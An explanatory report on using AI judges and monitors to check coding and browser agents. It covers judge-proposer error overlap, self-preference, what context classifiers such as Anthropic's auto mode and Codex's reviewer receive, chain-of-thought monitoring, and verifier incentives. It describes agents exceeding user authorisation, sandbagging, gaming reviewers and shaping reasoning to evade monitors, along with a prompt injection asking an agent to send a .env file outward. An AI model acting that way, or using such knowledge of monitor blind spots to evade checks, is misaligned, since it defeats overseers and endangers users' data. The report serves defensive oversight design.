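Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap differently. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

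CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they should agree on about 81% of questions. If they agree on 90% instead, CAPA is about 0.47, or nearly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie does not count as a firm choice.

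Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' true accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across 130 models, the mistakes of different developers' models overlapped more as accuracy rose. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes leniency would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

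In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) come closest to what people building these systems need to know, because they measured how often judges accept wrong answers. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from logic puzzles to factual questions. They define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the proposer's answers that are correct. This approximates how much a system would improve if the proposer kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

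Suppose a proposer is right 80% of the time. Judge A accepts 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so 86% of its verdicts are correct. Judge B accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are correct. Of the answers each judge accepts, 87% are right for A and 94% for B. Judge B is less accurate overall but improves on the proposer's 80% by about twice as much, though it also rejects many more right answers.

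Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more the text of a judge's own solutions resembled the proposer's, the more of the proposer's wrong answers the judge accepted.

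Training for reasoning widened the difference between related and unrelated judges. One likely reason is that reasoning models already recheck their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already removed the errors it can detect, another check by the same model will find little. Judges also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

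None of these studies covers the models that run coding agents in late 2026, and exam questions are a poor stand-in for database commands. Lu and colleagues also count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both. The studies' figures are therefore a weak guide to how many errors a particular judge will miss, but the effect of similarity is in the same direction in all three.

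### How many votes a panel is worth

A builder who cannot tell which judge is independent might use several and count votes. Correlated errors reduce the value of that as well. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.39 no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. The formula assumes that the judges are roughly interchangeable.

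*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were less correlated, at 0.206 on average, and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

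These follow-ups disagree about how much a change of model family helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so changing the family added much more than changing the prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted a similar pattern before its analysis, but concludes that neither family nor prompt style simply explains the shared errors. It also reports a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model seems to help, but it leaves much of the overlap in errors.

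A panel of judges sometimes outperforms its best member, but not always. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. But in *PRIMEAPE*, a test in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that a vote among the five best judges predicted human preferences slightly less well than the best single judge, scoring 48.9 against 49.4.

Judges can also agree because they share a taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people as raters of answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with one another. On a criterion with checkable requirements, that figure was 88%. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence when nobody can check the answer.

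### Whether judges favour their own family

A related judge might also be lenient because it favours the proposer's style. Researchers call this self-preference when a model favours its own outputs, and same-family preference when it favours a related model's. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues studied requires the conversation to present the work as the judge's own, but these preferences do not. Researchers dispute whether judges have them, largely because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones.

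*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a study can be designed to separate the two. It used open models from four families: Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers. If a judge's choice changed with the order, each answer received half a point.

Awuni and colleagues test the Qwen judge for bias by giving the same answers to different judges. They check whether Qwen answers receive more points from the Qwen judge than from the other three. Higher scores from the Qwen judge for Qwen answers than for other answers would not be enough to show bias, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group and a fair judge would also score them higher.

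| Answers from | Points from own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's points for this family minus its points for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges show the same preference for their own family's answers, 7.6 percentage points. On the obvious measure, in the last column, Qwen looks heavily biased, while Yi looks neutral because its answers were weak enough to mask its judge's preference for them.

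This comparison does not rule out that the related judge is right about its relative's answers and the other three are wrong. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts for a subset of comparisons, and the preference did not shrink. Familiarity was a better explanation, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

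Two other studies, which used human judgements as the reference, also found that judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many extra points a judge gives to its own or a relative's answer when people have rated the answers equally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both themselves and their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and the small Llama 3 8B gave its own answers fewer points. The human ratings are imperfect, though. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Such measures can be low when most ratings are alike, but any imprecision in the ratings could make some real differences in quality look like bias. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both people and unrelated judges,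 and found a preference in nine of twelve related pairs.

Other researchers attribute much of models' preference for their own answers to real quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where the right answer is known. They looked at cases in which exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they chose their own answer more often. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this less common.

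Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured a judge's bias toward its own answers by subtracting the verdict of a panel of three other models from the judge's verdict. They found less bias in larger models. This need not contradict the previous result, because they averaged over all answers, while Chen, Wei and colleagues looked specifically at the judge's mistakes. A strong model can be fair on average and still favour its own answers when they are wrong. Rewriting both answers in one style reduced the bias, from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for one small Llama model, which suggests that style accounted for much of it. The panel is an imperfect reference because its models may share errors with the judge.

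*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no detectable self-preference. It reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Models generally liked model-written text, but they chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than these general tastes would predict, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could reliably detect a preference of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one might exist.

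Żatuchin's method gives a preference of 14.8 points when applied to an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues. In that experiment, models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes for itself repeats what the model has already learned, whereas all the product descriptions drew on the same facts. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. In the better-controlled comparisons, a preference for a familiar style seems to add a few points at most, which can change a close ranking. A factual error shared by proposer and judge is more dangerous in a gate, because the judge then has no basis for rejecting it.

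### When coder and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that comments on proposed code changes, and compares its performance in real use on code written by the Codex coding agent and by people. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model with different tasks. If they shared blind spots, one might expect the reviewer to do worse on Codex's code than on people's.

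The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and take this as a sign that the shared model has not meaningfully weakened oversight.

These percentages cannot settle that question because they show how often people acted on a comment, which is closer to precision than to recall. If Codex makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it for the same reason, the reviewer leaves no comment and neither percentage changes. The seven-point difference could also arise because people give Codex different kinds of work than they do themselves, or because they care less about polishing code they did not write.

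A second test did measure recall. OpenAI took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then limited how much computation the current reviewer could use to look for them. The current reviewer found many serious problems even with little computation. However, it consistently found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as OpenAI lowered the limit.

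Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, but so would subtler errors remaining in Codex's code. The test also included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found, so it left out any error that both reviewers would miss. The recall figures are therefore probably too high, perhaps more so for Codex's code.

OpenAI could help to tell these explanations apart by using Awuni and colleagues' design and giving the same two sets of code to a reviewer from another developer. If that reviewer also did worse on Codex's code, the errors in that code are probably harder for any reviewer to find. If it found a similar share of the errors in both sets, shared blind spots would be the better explanation. The test would need errors that neither reviewer had helped to find.

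### Testing candidates on the proposer's own errors

Since family, developer and general accuracy are all poor guides, a builder has to test candidate judges on the proposer they will check. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. In practice:

1. Collect errors that this proposer has made in real work, such as changes that someone later reverted, failures that tests exposed and actions that users objected to. Do not rely on any of the candidates to find them, since that would leave out the errors they miss.
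2. Add good proposals from the same proposer, so that false blocks show up too.
3. Run every candidate with the instructions and evidence it would have in use.
4. Adjust the candidates to a similar false-block rate where possible, then compare their recall on the errors, separately for each class of action that matters.

A general benchmark cannot replace this, because it mostly contains other models' errors or errors that people invented.

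With a small collection of known errors, one judge can look better than another by chance. Suppose candidate A catches 80 of 100 known errors and candidate B catches 72. They catch 66 of the same errors, so the comparison depends on the 14 that only A catches and the 6 that only B catches. Two equally good judges would differ at least that much by chance about one time in nine, so the builder should collect more errors before paying much extra for A. The builder should also repeat the test when the proposer changes, because its errors will change too.

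### A stronger relative or a weaker stranger

The best judge is often a strong model from a different family than the proposer. In tests by Lu and colleagues, strong reasoning models judged best when the answers came from other model families. But cost, privacy or a company's contracts may limit the choice to a strong model from the proposer's family and a weaker one from another.

There is a good case for choosing a strong judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models which solved more problems were usually better at picking the correct answer from a pair, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across their three kinds of task. A weak judge's errors may be independent of the proposer's only because so many of them are random. But a more able model doesn't always catch more errors. Kimi K2.6 caught more invalid proofs than Claude Opus 4.8, even though it wrote weaker proofs itself.

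In the earlier example, the proposer errs on 1% of easy steps and 50% of hard ones. A strong related judge errs on 0.5% of the easy steps and 40% of the hard ones. A weaker, unrelated judge errs on 10% of steps, whether they are easy or hard for the proposer.

| | Strong related judge | Weaker unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over all steps | 4.5% | 10% |
| Recall on the proposer's errors | 66% | 90% |
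| Good steps wrongly blocked | 2.6% | 10% |

The related judge makes less than half as many errors overall but misses more than three times as many of the proposer's errors. If the two judges cost the same to run, the decision rule for whether a judge is worth using favors the weaker one when a bad step does more than about five times as much harm as a false block. Commands that could delete data easily meet that condition. For edits that the user can undo in a second, the related judge would be less annoying and probably good enough.

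These figures assume that the weaker model's errors are unrelated, which the overlap studies give reason to doubt. If the weaker model also erred on 40% of the hard steps, it would have no advantage. A builder who has to use the related model can still reduce the overlap, for example by hiding the proposer's reasoning from the judge or adding tests that do not depend on a model's judgment.

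## Deciding what the judge may see

The harness decides what the judge reads. In the branch-deletion case, the judge needs facts about the repository, such as whether the branches hold work that exists nowhere else. The easiest place to find those facts is the agent's conversation, which records every command the agent ran and every output it received. But the conversation also contains the agent's account of what it is doing, which may be mistaken or one-sided, and it can contain text from strangers. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or a file to take control of any model that reads them. This attack, called prompt injection, can target the judge as well as the agent if both read the same text.

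### What auto mode removes

In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the conversation. The harness strips out the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls, and everything the tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files were its own, and the classifier could easily accept the claim. Anthropic also removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive that instruction, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send the user's secrets to an outside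 address, and it can refuse simply because the user didn't ask for that.

A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection attempt. The probe does not control the agent's actions. To succeed, an attacker has to get hostile text past the probe and then get the resulting action past a classifier that does not see that text.

The tool calls still give the classifier a lot of information. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script would do.

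Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the set of real cases in which agents had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses of the three designs, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested because it could no longer see the requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the published set has only 52 cases, so a few verdicts could account for the differences. Because Anthropic added the prose and the tool results together, it is also unclear whether both made the classifier worse.

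Without tool results, the classifier can't tell where a detail in a command came from. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier would see the request and the command to delete a particular job, but not the list, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had looked the job up properly, guessed or invented the identifier. Anthropic has the classifier block the command, since the job might belong to someone else. An agent that had found the right job would also be blocked and have to go back and ask.

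When one agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent receives its instructions where a user's messages would normally be. A classifier watching only the subagent would therefore treat those instructions as the user's own. To avoid this, Anthropic has the classifier review the task when the first agent hands it over, while the real user's messages are still in view.

### Facts that do not come from the agent

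Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the repository. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the output of `git status`, which lists changes not yet in the project's history. Before the agent pushes code to a server, Anthropic checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The command alone may not show this, and a push that would be routine to the team's private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

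These additions followed a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the repository's visibility and state, and rules for handling data. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new rules may explain some of the improvement, and Anthropic does not report whether false blocks rose.

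Codex's reviewer gets more of the conversation than auto mode's classifier does. OpenAI gives it the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could use the tool outputs to check whether a job identifier came from a list. It is also exposed to the agent's framing and to any hostile text in those outputs.

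An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs can't settle whether stripping is better, though its results seem to favour it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. In modes without these safeguards, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models already resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

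### Chrome's critic

Browser agents mostly read pages written by strangers, so Google doesn't show those pages to its judge. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and chooses each action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't insert text into its input directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job. When the critic rejects an action, it returns the reason to the planner, which can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

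Google applies the same isolation to the choice of websites. A gating function, which also reads no untrusted content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. A variant of the critic checks a new site before the browser opens it. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the critic as analysing only an action's metadata, so Google seems to have kept this restriction.

The critic can recognise an action that has nothing to do with the task, but it has little basis for judging whether the planner read a page correctly. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest kettle with free returns, and the planner proposes adding one to the basket. The critic can see that this fits the goal, but it can't check the other prices or the returns terms unless the metadata happens to include them. Chrome partly addresses this by asking the user before a purchase. Neither Parker nor Berschadski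 gives error rates for the critic, so it is hard to say how much the missing context reduces its accuracy.

### When a reviewer needs the whole repository

Reviewing code requires much more context. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. This makes reviews fast but hides how the change affects other parts of the program. Suppose a change makes a function return times in UTC instead of local time. The new lines may be correct, but a report elsewhere in the program now shows the wrong hours. A reviewer limited to the diff can miss that. It can also raise false alarms, such as warning that a check is missing when another file already performs it.

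OpenAI had people rate reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI reports the combined effect of repository access and running code, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

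A reviewer also needs to know the project's rules. In another evaluation, OpenAI planted violations of a repository's written guidance in code changes. Reviewers that had the guidance found 98% of them, while a reviewer without it found 58.3%. But if the agent can edit the file that contains the rules, the harness should take them from a version from before the agent started work.

### Checking the world instead of the record

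Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier system goes further and treats the agent's record as insufficient evidence for most claims. The verifier sets the conditions for a correct result without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to, for example, passing the tests it was given.

Each condition then gets one of two labels. The agent's log is acceptable evidence for a "record" condition, such as whether the agent ran a particular command. A "world" condition must hold in the files the agent delivered, and the log cannot confirm or refute it. For example, even if the log shows that the agent's tests passed, the claim that the program works still needs a new check. A final result supported only by the log stays unverified. The checks run in an isolated copy of the agent's environment with the network turned off, which limits what hostile code could do.

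The system outperformed a judge that read only transcripts. Both used the same underlying model, so a more capable model can't explain the advantage, but the system used much more computation, which could explain part of it.

The labels did not always keep the agent's mistakes from affecting the judgment. In one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query, but it got the ranking wrong. The system accepted the answer because it matched the agent's own recorded ranking. When Sun and colleagues used a stronger model in every judging role, the system confirmed only what was in the log and declined to verify the result. On a database-recovery task, however, both models accepted a wrong result after comparing it with a database that the agent itself had repaired. Inspecting files directly gives independent evidence only if the proposer did not produce the files used as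 the standard.

### Whether to read the chain of thought

Auto mode's classifier and Codex's reviewer both decide without seeing the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Without that reasoning, a judge can't always tell why an agent acted as it did. If an agent does poor work on safety research, for example, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose.

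*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls the chance to read a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) names two conditions for this text to be useful. A person must be able to follow it (legibility), and it must contain all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output (coverage). Several leading models of the time scored well on both.

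OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares judges that see different parts of an agent's work, using a set of tests that OpenAI researchers published in 2025. The agent performs a task, and a second model, the judge, answers a question about what the agent did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the agent's answer. The judge sees the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI's score combines the share of cases the judge catches when the behavior occurred with the share it clears when the behavior did not occur. Judges that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than judges that saw only actions and outputs.

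The advantage has become less dependable with GPT-6 Astra. Astra was harder to judge from its chain of thought at most lengths than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and usually harder to judge even when the judge saw everything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a judge needs. The problem was different on one set of health questions, where a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but a judge reading the chain of thought would have found a coherent explanation that seemed independent of that opinion.

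Astra was easier than its predecessor to judge from actions and outputs alone. Part of this gain was real, because its final answers more often mentioned that it had used a hint. OpenAI attributes other gains to quirks of the tests, including mistakes the judge made on the older model's work.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking at shaping its chain of thought when told to. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's success rates for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one): 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by grading the chain of thought during training, and it has found that the change goes along with a greater ability to work without writing out reasoning. The commentary questions whether that ability explains the whole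 change, partly because an OpenAI paper from March found that reinforcement learning made chains of thought less controllable, the reverse of what happened with Astra.

OpenAI and the commentary also disagree about how worried to be now. OpenAI says it would soon lose much of its confidence in its monitors if later models declined in the same way. The commentary argues that the existing results already justify losing confidence. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI points out that the most troubling findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It still wants auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

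A stronger judge can't make up for information missing from the text it reads. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), replacing a weak judge with a much more capable one raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, and it helped only where the chain of thought contained relevant information. The reasoning can also mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's reasoning while keeping its actions and observations fixed could raise judges' false positive rates (how often they marked a failed task as a success) by up to 90%. Warning the judges helped only partly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes the sensible position that reading the reasoning has an advantage over inspecting actions alone but does not make that reasoning "ground truth".

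A builder can use the chain of thought without letting it excuse an action. One judge reads the request, the action and the facts, and decides whether to allow the action. A separate monitor reads the chain of thought and can raise an alarm, but it can't overturn the judge's rejection. A persuasive explanation therefore can't get a rejected action approved, though an admission of bad intent can still get an action blocked. The monitor will cause some acceptable actions to be blocked, and an empty chain of thought should not count as evidence of good intent.

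### Why more context helped one judge and hurt another

Anthropic's classifier did worse with more context, while OpenAI's code reviewer did better, possibly because of who selected that context. Anthropic had added the agent's commentary and tool results, so the agent had chosen what to look up and how to describe it. OpenAI's reviewer could choose which files to open and could run the code to test its suspicions. Anthropic's later additions fit this explanation, because `git status` shows the state of the repository even if the agent is wrong about it.

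The two judges also answered different questions. One had to decide whether a user authorised a deletion, which depends mainly on what the user wrote, and that can be easy to miss in a long transcript. The other had to decide whether a code change works, which depends on the rest of the program. A builder should therefore start from the question and list the facts that would change the verdict. The harness should take each fact from a source that the proposer did not write or select, if one exists.

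Evidence from such a source can still carry an attack. For example, a file in a repository may contain a comment addressed to any model that reads it, including the judge. If a program can supply the evidence as a short answer in a fixed form, such as "public" or "private", the judge doesn't need the raw text, and the answer leaves almost no room for an attack. A code reviewer has to read the text itself, so it should not be able to change files outside its sandbox or access secrets.

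### Inputs for a file-deletion request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clear out old build files", meaning files that the project's tools generate and can recreate. The agent proposes deleting the `output` folder and says that everything in it is generated. But the folder also contains `results.csv`, a table that the user edited by hand yesterday and never added to the project's history.

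| Input | Treatment | What the judge learns, or why the harness withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Include | The user authorised deleting old build files but did not name `output` |
| Exact deletion command | Include | The command removes the whole folder, without using the recycle bin |
| Agent's earlier tool calls | Include | The agent did not create the folder in this session |
| Agent's explanation | Strip | The claim that everything is generated is what the judge has to test |
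| Agent's earlier listing of the folder | Strip and fetch afresh | The agent may have listed only part of the folder, and its contents may have changed |
| Folder's real location, file names and dates | Fetch afresh | Someone changed `results.csv` yesterday |
| `git status`, including ignored files | Fetch afresh | The project's history has no copy of `results.csv` |
| Backups | Fetch afresh | The latest backup is a week old, so it lacks yesterday's edits |
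| Project's rules on protected files | Fetch from a version that predates the session | No rule covers this folder |
| Text inside the files | Leave out | Names, dates and status are enough here, and the text could contain hostile instructions |
| Agent's chain of thought | Send to a separate monitor | The monitor can raise an alarm but cannot approve the deletion |

With these inputs, the judge has good reason to block the command and suggest deleting only the files that the project's tools can recreate. The harness should repeat the lookups just before any revised command runs, because the user may save another file in the meantime.

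## Rewarding the judge for honest verdicts

A judge with the right evidence can still give bad verdicts if something rewards it for them. A human inspector might want a fee, a bribe or an early finish. A language model has no use for these, so "incentive" needs a more precise definition when the judge is a model.

One incentive is the reward developers use in training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a scoring rule that favours approvals will tend to produce a lenient judge. The same model will also usually block more if its prompt tells it to refuse in doubtful cases. If users complain about false blocks but rarely notice wrong approvals, the developer may keep loosening the prompt until the judge is lenient, even if its training never rewarded leniency.

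### Why Codex's reviewer has only one job

Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI separates the two roles in Codex partly because training the main agent to finish tasks gives it an incentive to get past approval boundaries. Suppose the agent needs to download a package and the sandbox blocks it. Getting permission would help the agent finish, so if it also made the decision, its training would favour approval. The separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects.

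However, the separation is mainly in the instructions. At release, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model that may bring habits from being trained to finish tasks.

OpenAI tracks two measures that together would expose a reviewer that approved or denied everything. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own use of Codex, which the company treats as a sign of usability, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and it stops a session after repeated denials to make such attempts less likely.

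### The verifier's dilemma

Even a judge that gains nothing from approving may have a reason not to check. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues described this problem, the verifier's dilemma, in 2015. They were studying Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions. At the time, its members, called miners, competed for a reward by trying to add the next block of transactions. They were also supposed to check one another's blocks, but Ethereum paid nothing for this, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier’s Dilemma* (2020). A miner who stopped to check fell behind in the competition to add the next block.

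In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) argue that deterring cheating removes the reason to check for it. If nobody cheats, each verifier can save effort by reporting success without looking, and if no verifier looks, cheating becomes worthwhile again. They prove that, when checking takes effort and honest work always passes, no scheme of rewards and penalties can make constant honesty and constant checking a stable outcome. Ordinary penalties can make cheating rarer but can't eliminate it.

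The calculation for a single judge is short. Let *c* be the effort of checking one proposal, *q* the share of proposals that are bad, *a* the probability that someone later audits a verdict, and *L* the penalty for approving a bad proposal. Assume that a careful check always finds the error. Approving without reading then costs the judge *a* × *q* × *L* on average, so checking pays only if

*a* × *q* × *L* ≥ *c*

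Suppose reading takes effort *c* = 1, the proposer errs with probability *q* = 0.001, a verdict is audited with probability *a* = 0.1, and the penalty for a missed error is *L* = 100. The average penalty for not reading is then 0.01, a hundredth of the effort that reading takes. Auditing every verdict would raise the average penalty only to 0.1. At the original audit rate, *L* would have to reach 10,000 before reading was worth the effort. A more reliable proposer makes the problem worse because it lowers *q*.

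Suppose the system plants a known error in 1% of cases. It can tell without an audit whether the judge caught one, so *a* is 1 for those cases. The expected penalty for approving everything unread is now 0.01 × 100, or 1, for the planted errors, plus about 0.01 for the real ones. The total is just above *c*, so the judge does better by checking. Since it can't tell which cases are planted, it has to read the real proposals as well. If a careful check finds only 80% of errors, the planted share has to rise to about 1.24% to keep checking worthwhile.

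If the judge were penalized only for missing errors, it could avoid every penalty by rejecting everything without reading it. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) therefore combines rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms.

### Forced errors in Truebit

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system in which people pay strangers to run long computations. A solver posts an answer and anyone may check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected a simple fee for checking because it gives no assurance that the verifier looked properly. A bounty for finding errors also fails if verifiers don't expect to find any, so Truebit offers a bounty and plants errors for them to find.

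The solver prepares a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one. In about one task in a thousand, chosen at random, the protocol requires the solver to publish the wrong one and pays for it. A verifier who reports this forced error wins a jackpot, which has to be about a thousand times the cost of one check to make regular checking worthwhile. A verifier who raises a false alarm pays for the resources the dispute used.

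To settle a dispute, the solver and the verifier compare their records of the computation at several points and find the first point where they differ. They then repeat the comparison on the steps between that point and the one before it. If they halve the stretch each time, they need about 20 rounds to narrow a million-step computation to a single disputed step, which is the only one the Ethereum network checks.

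Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that funding verification would require a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. They call the attraction of forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel", since people will look for ways to win jackpots without checking. For example, a solver might tip off a friend about a forced error.

Planted errors are also less effective against verifiers who want to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine them with payments that depend on how each verifier's report compares with the others'. These payments can be set without knowing the truth, but the analysis assumes that verifiers' observations are independent given the truth. Language models often make the same errors, so paying them for agreement could reward a shared mistake.

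### How far the dilemma applies to a model

The dilemma applies almost directly to human reviewers. Anthropic's paid testers had nothing at stake in the code, and they refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. When the judge is an AI, the operator pays for its effort, and missing an error doesn't change the deployed model unless developers use that case to retrain or replace it. Planting errors in live traffic can therefore measure how well an AI judge performs, but can't by itself make the judge more careful.

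The same problem can arise in training. If only one training example in a thousand is bad, a judge that always approves is right 99.9% of the time. Approving everything also takes very little reasoning, so a training rule that penalises long answers would favour it further.

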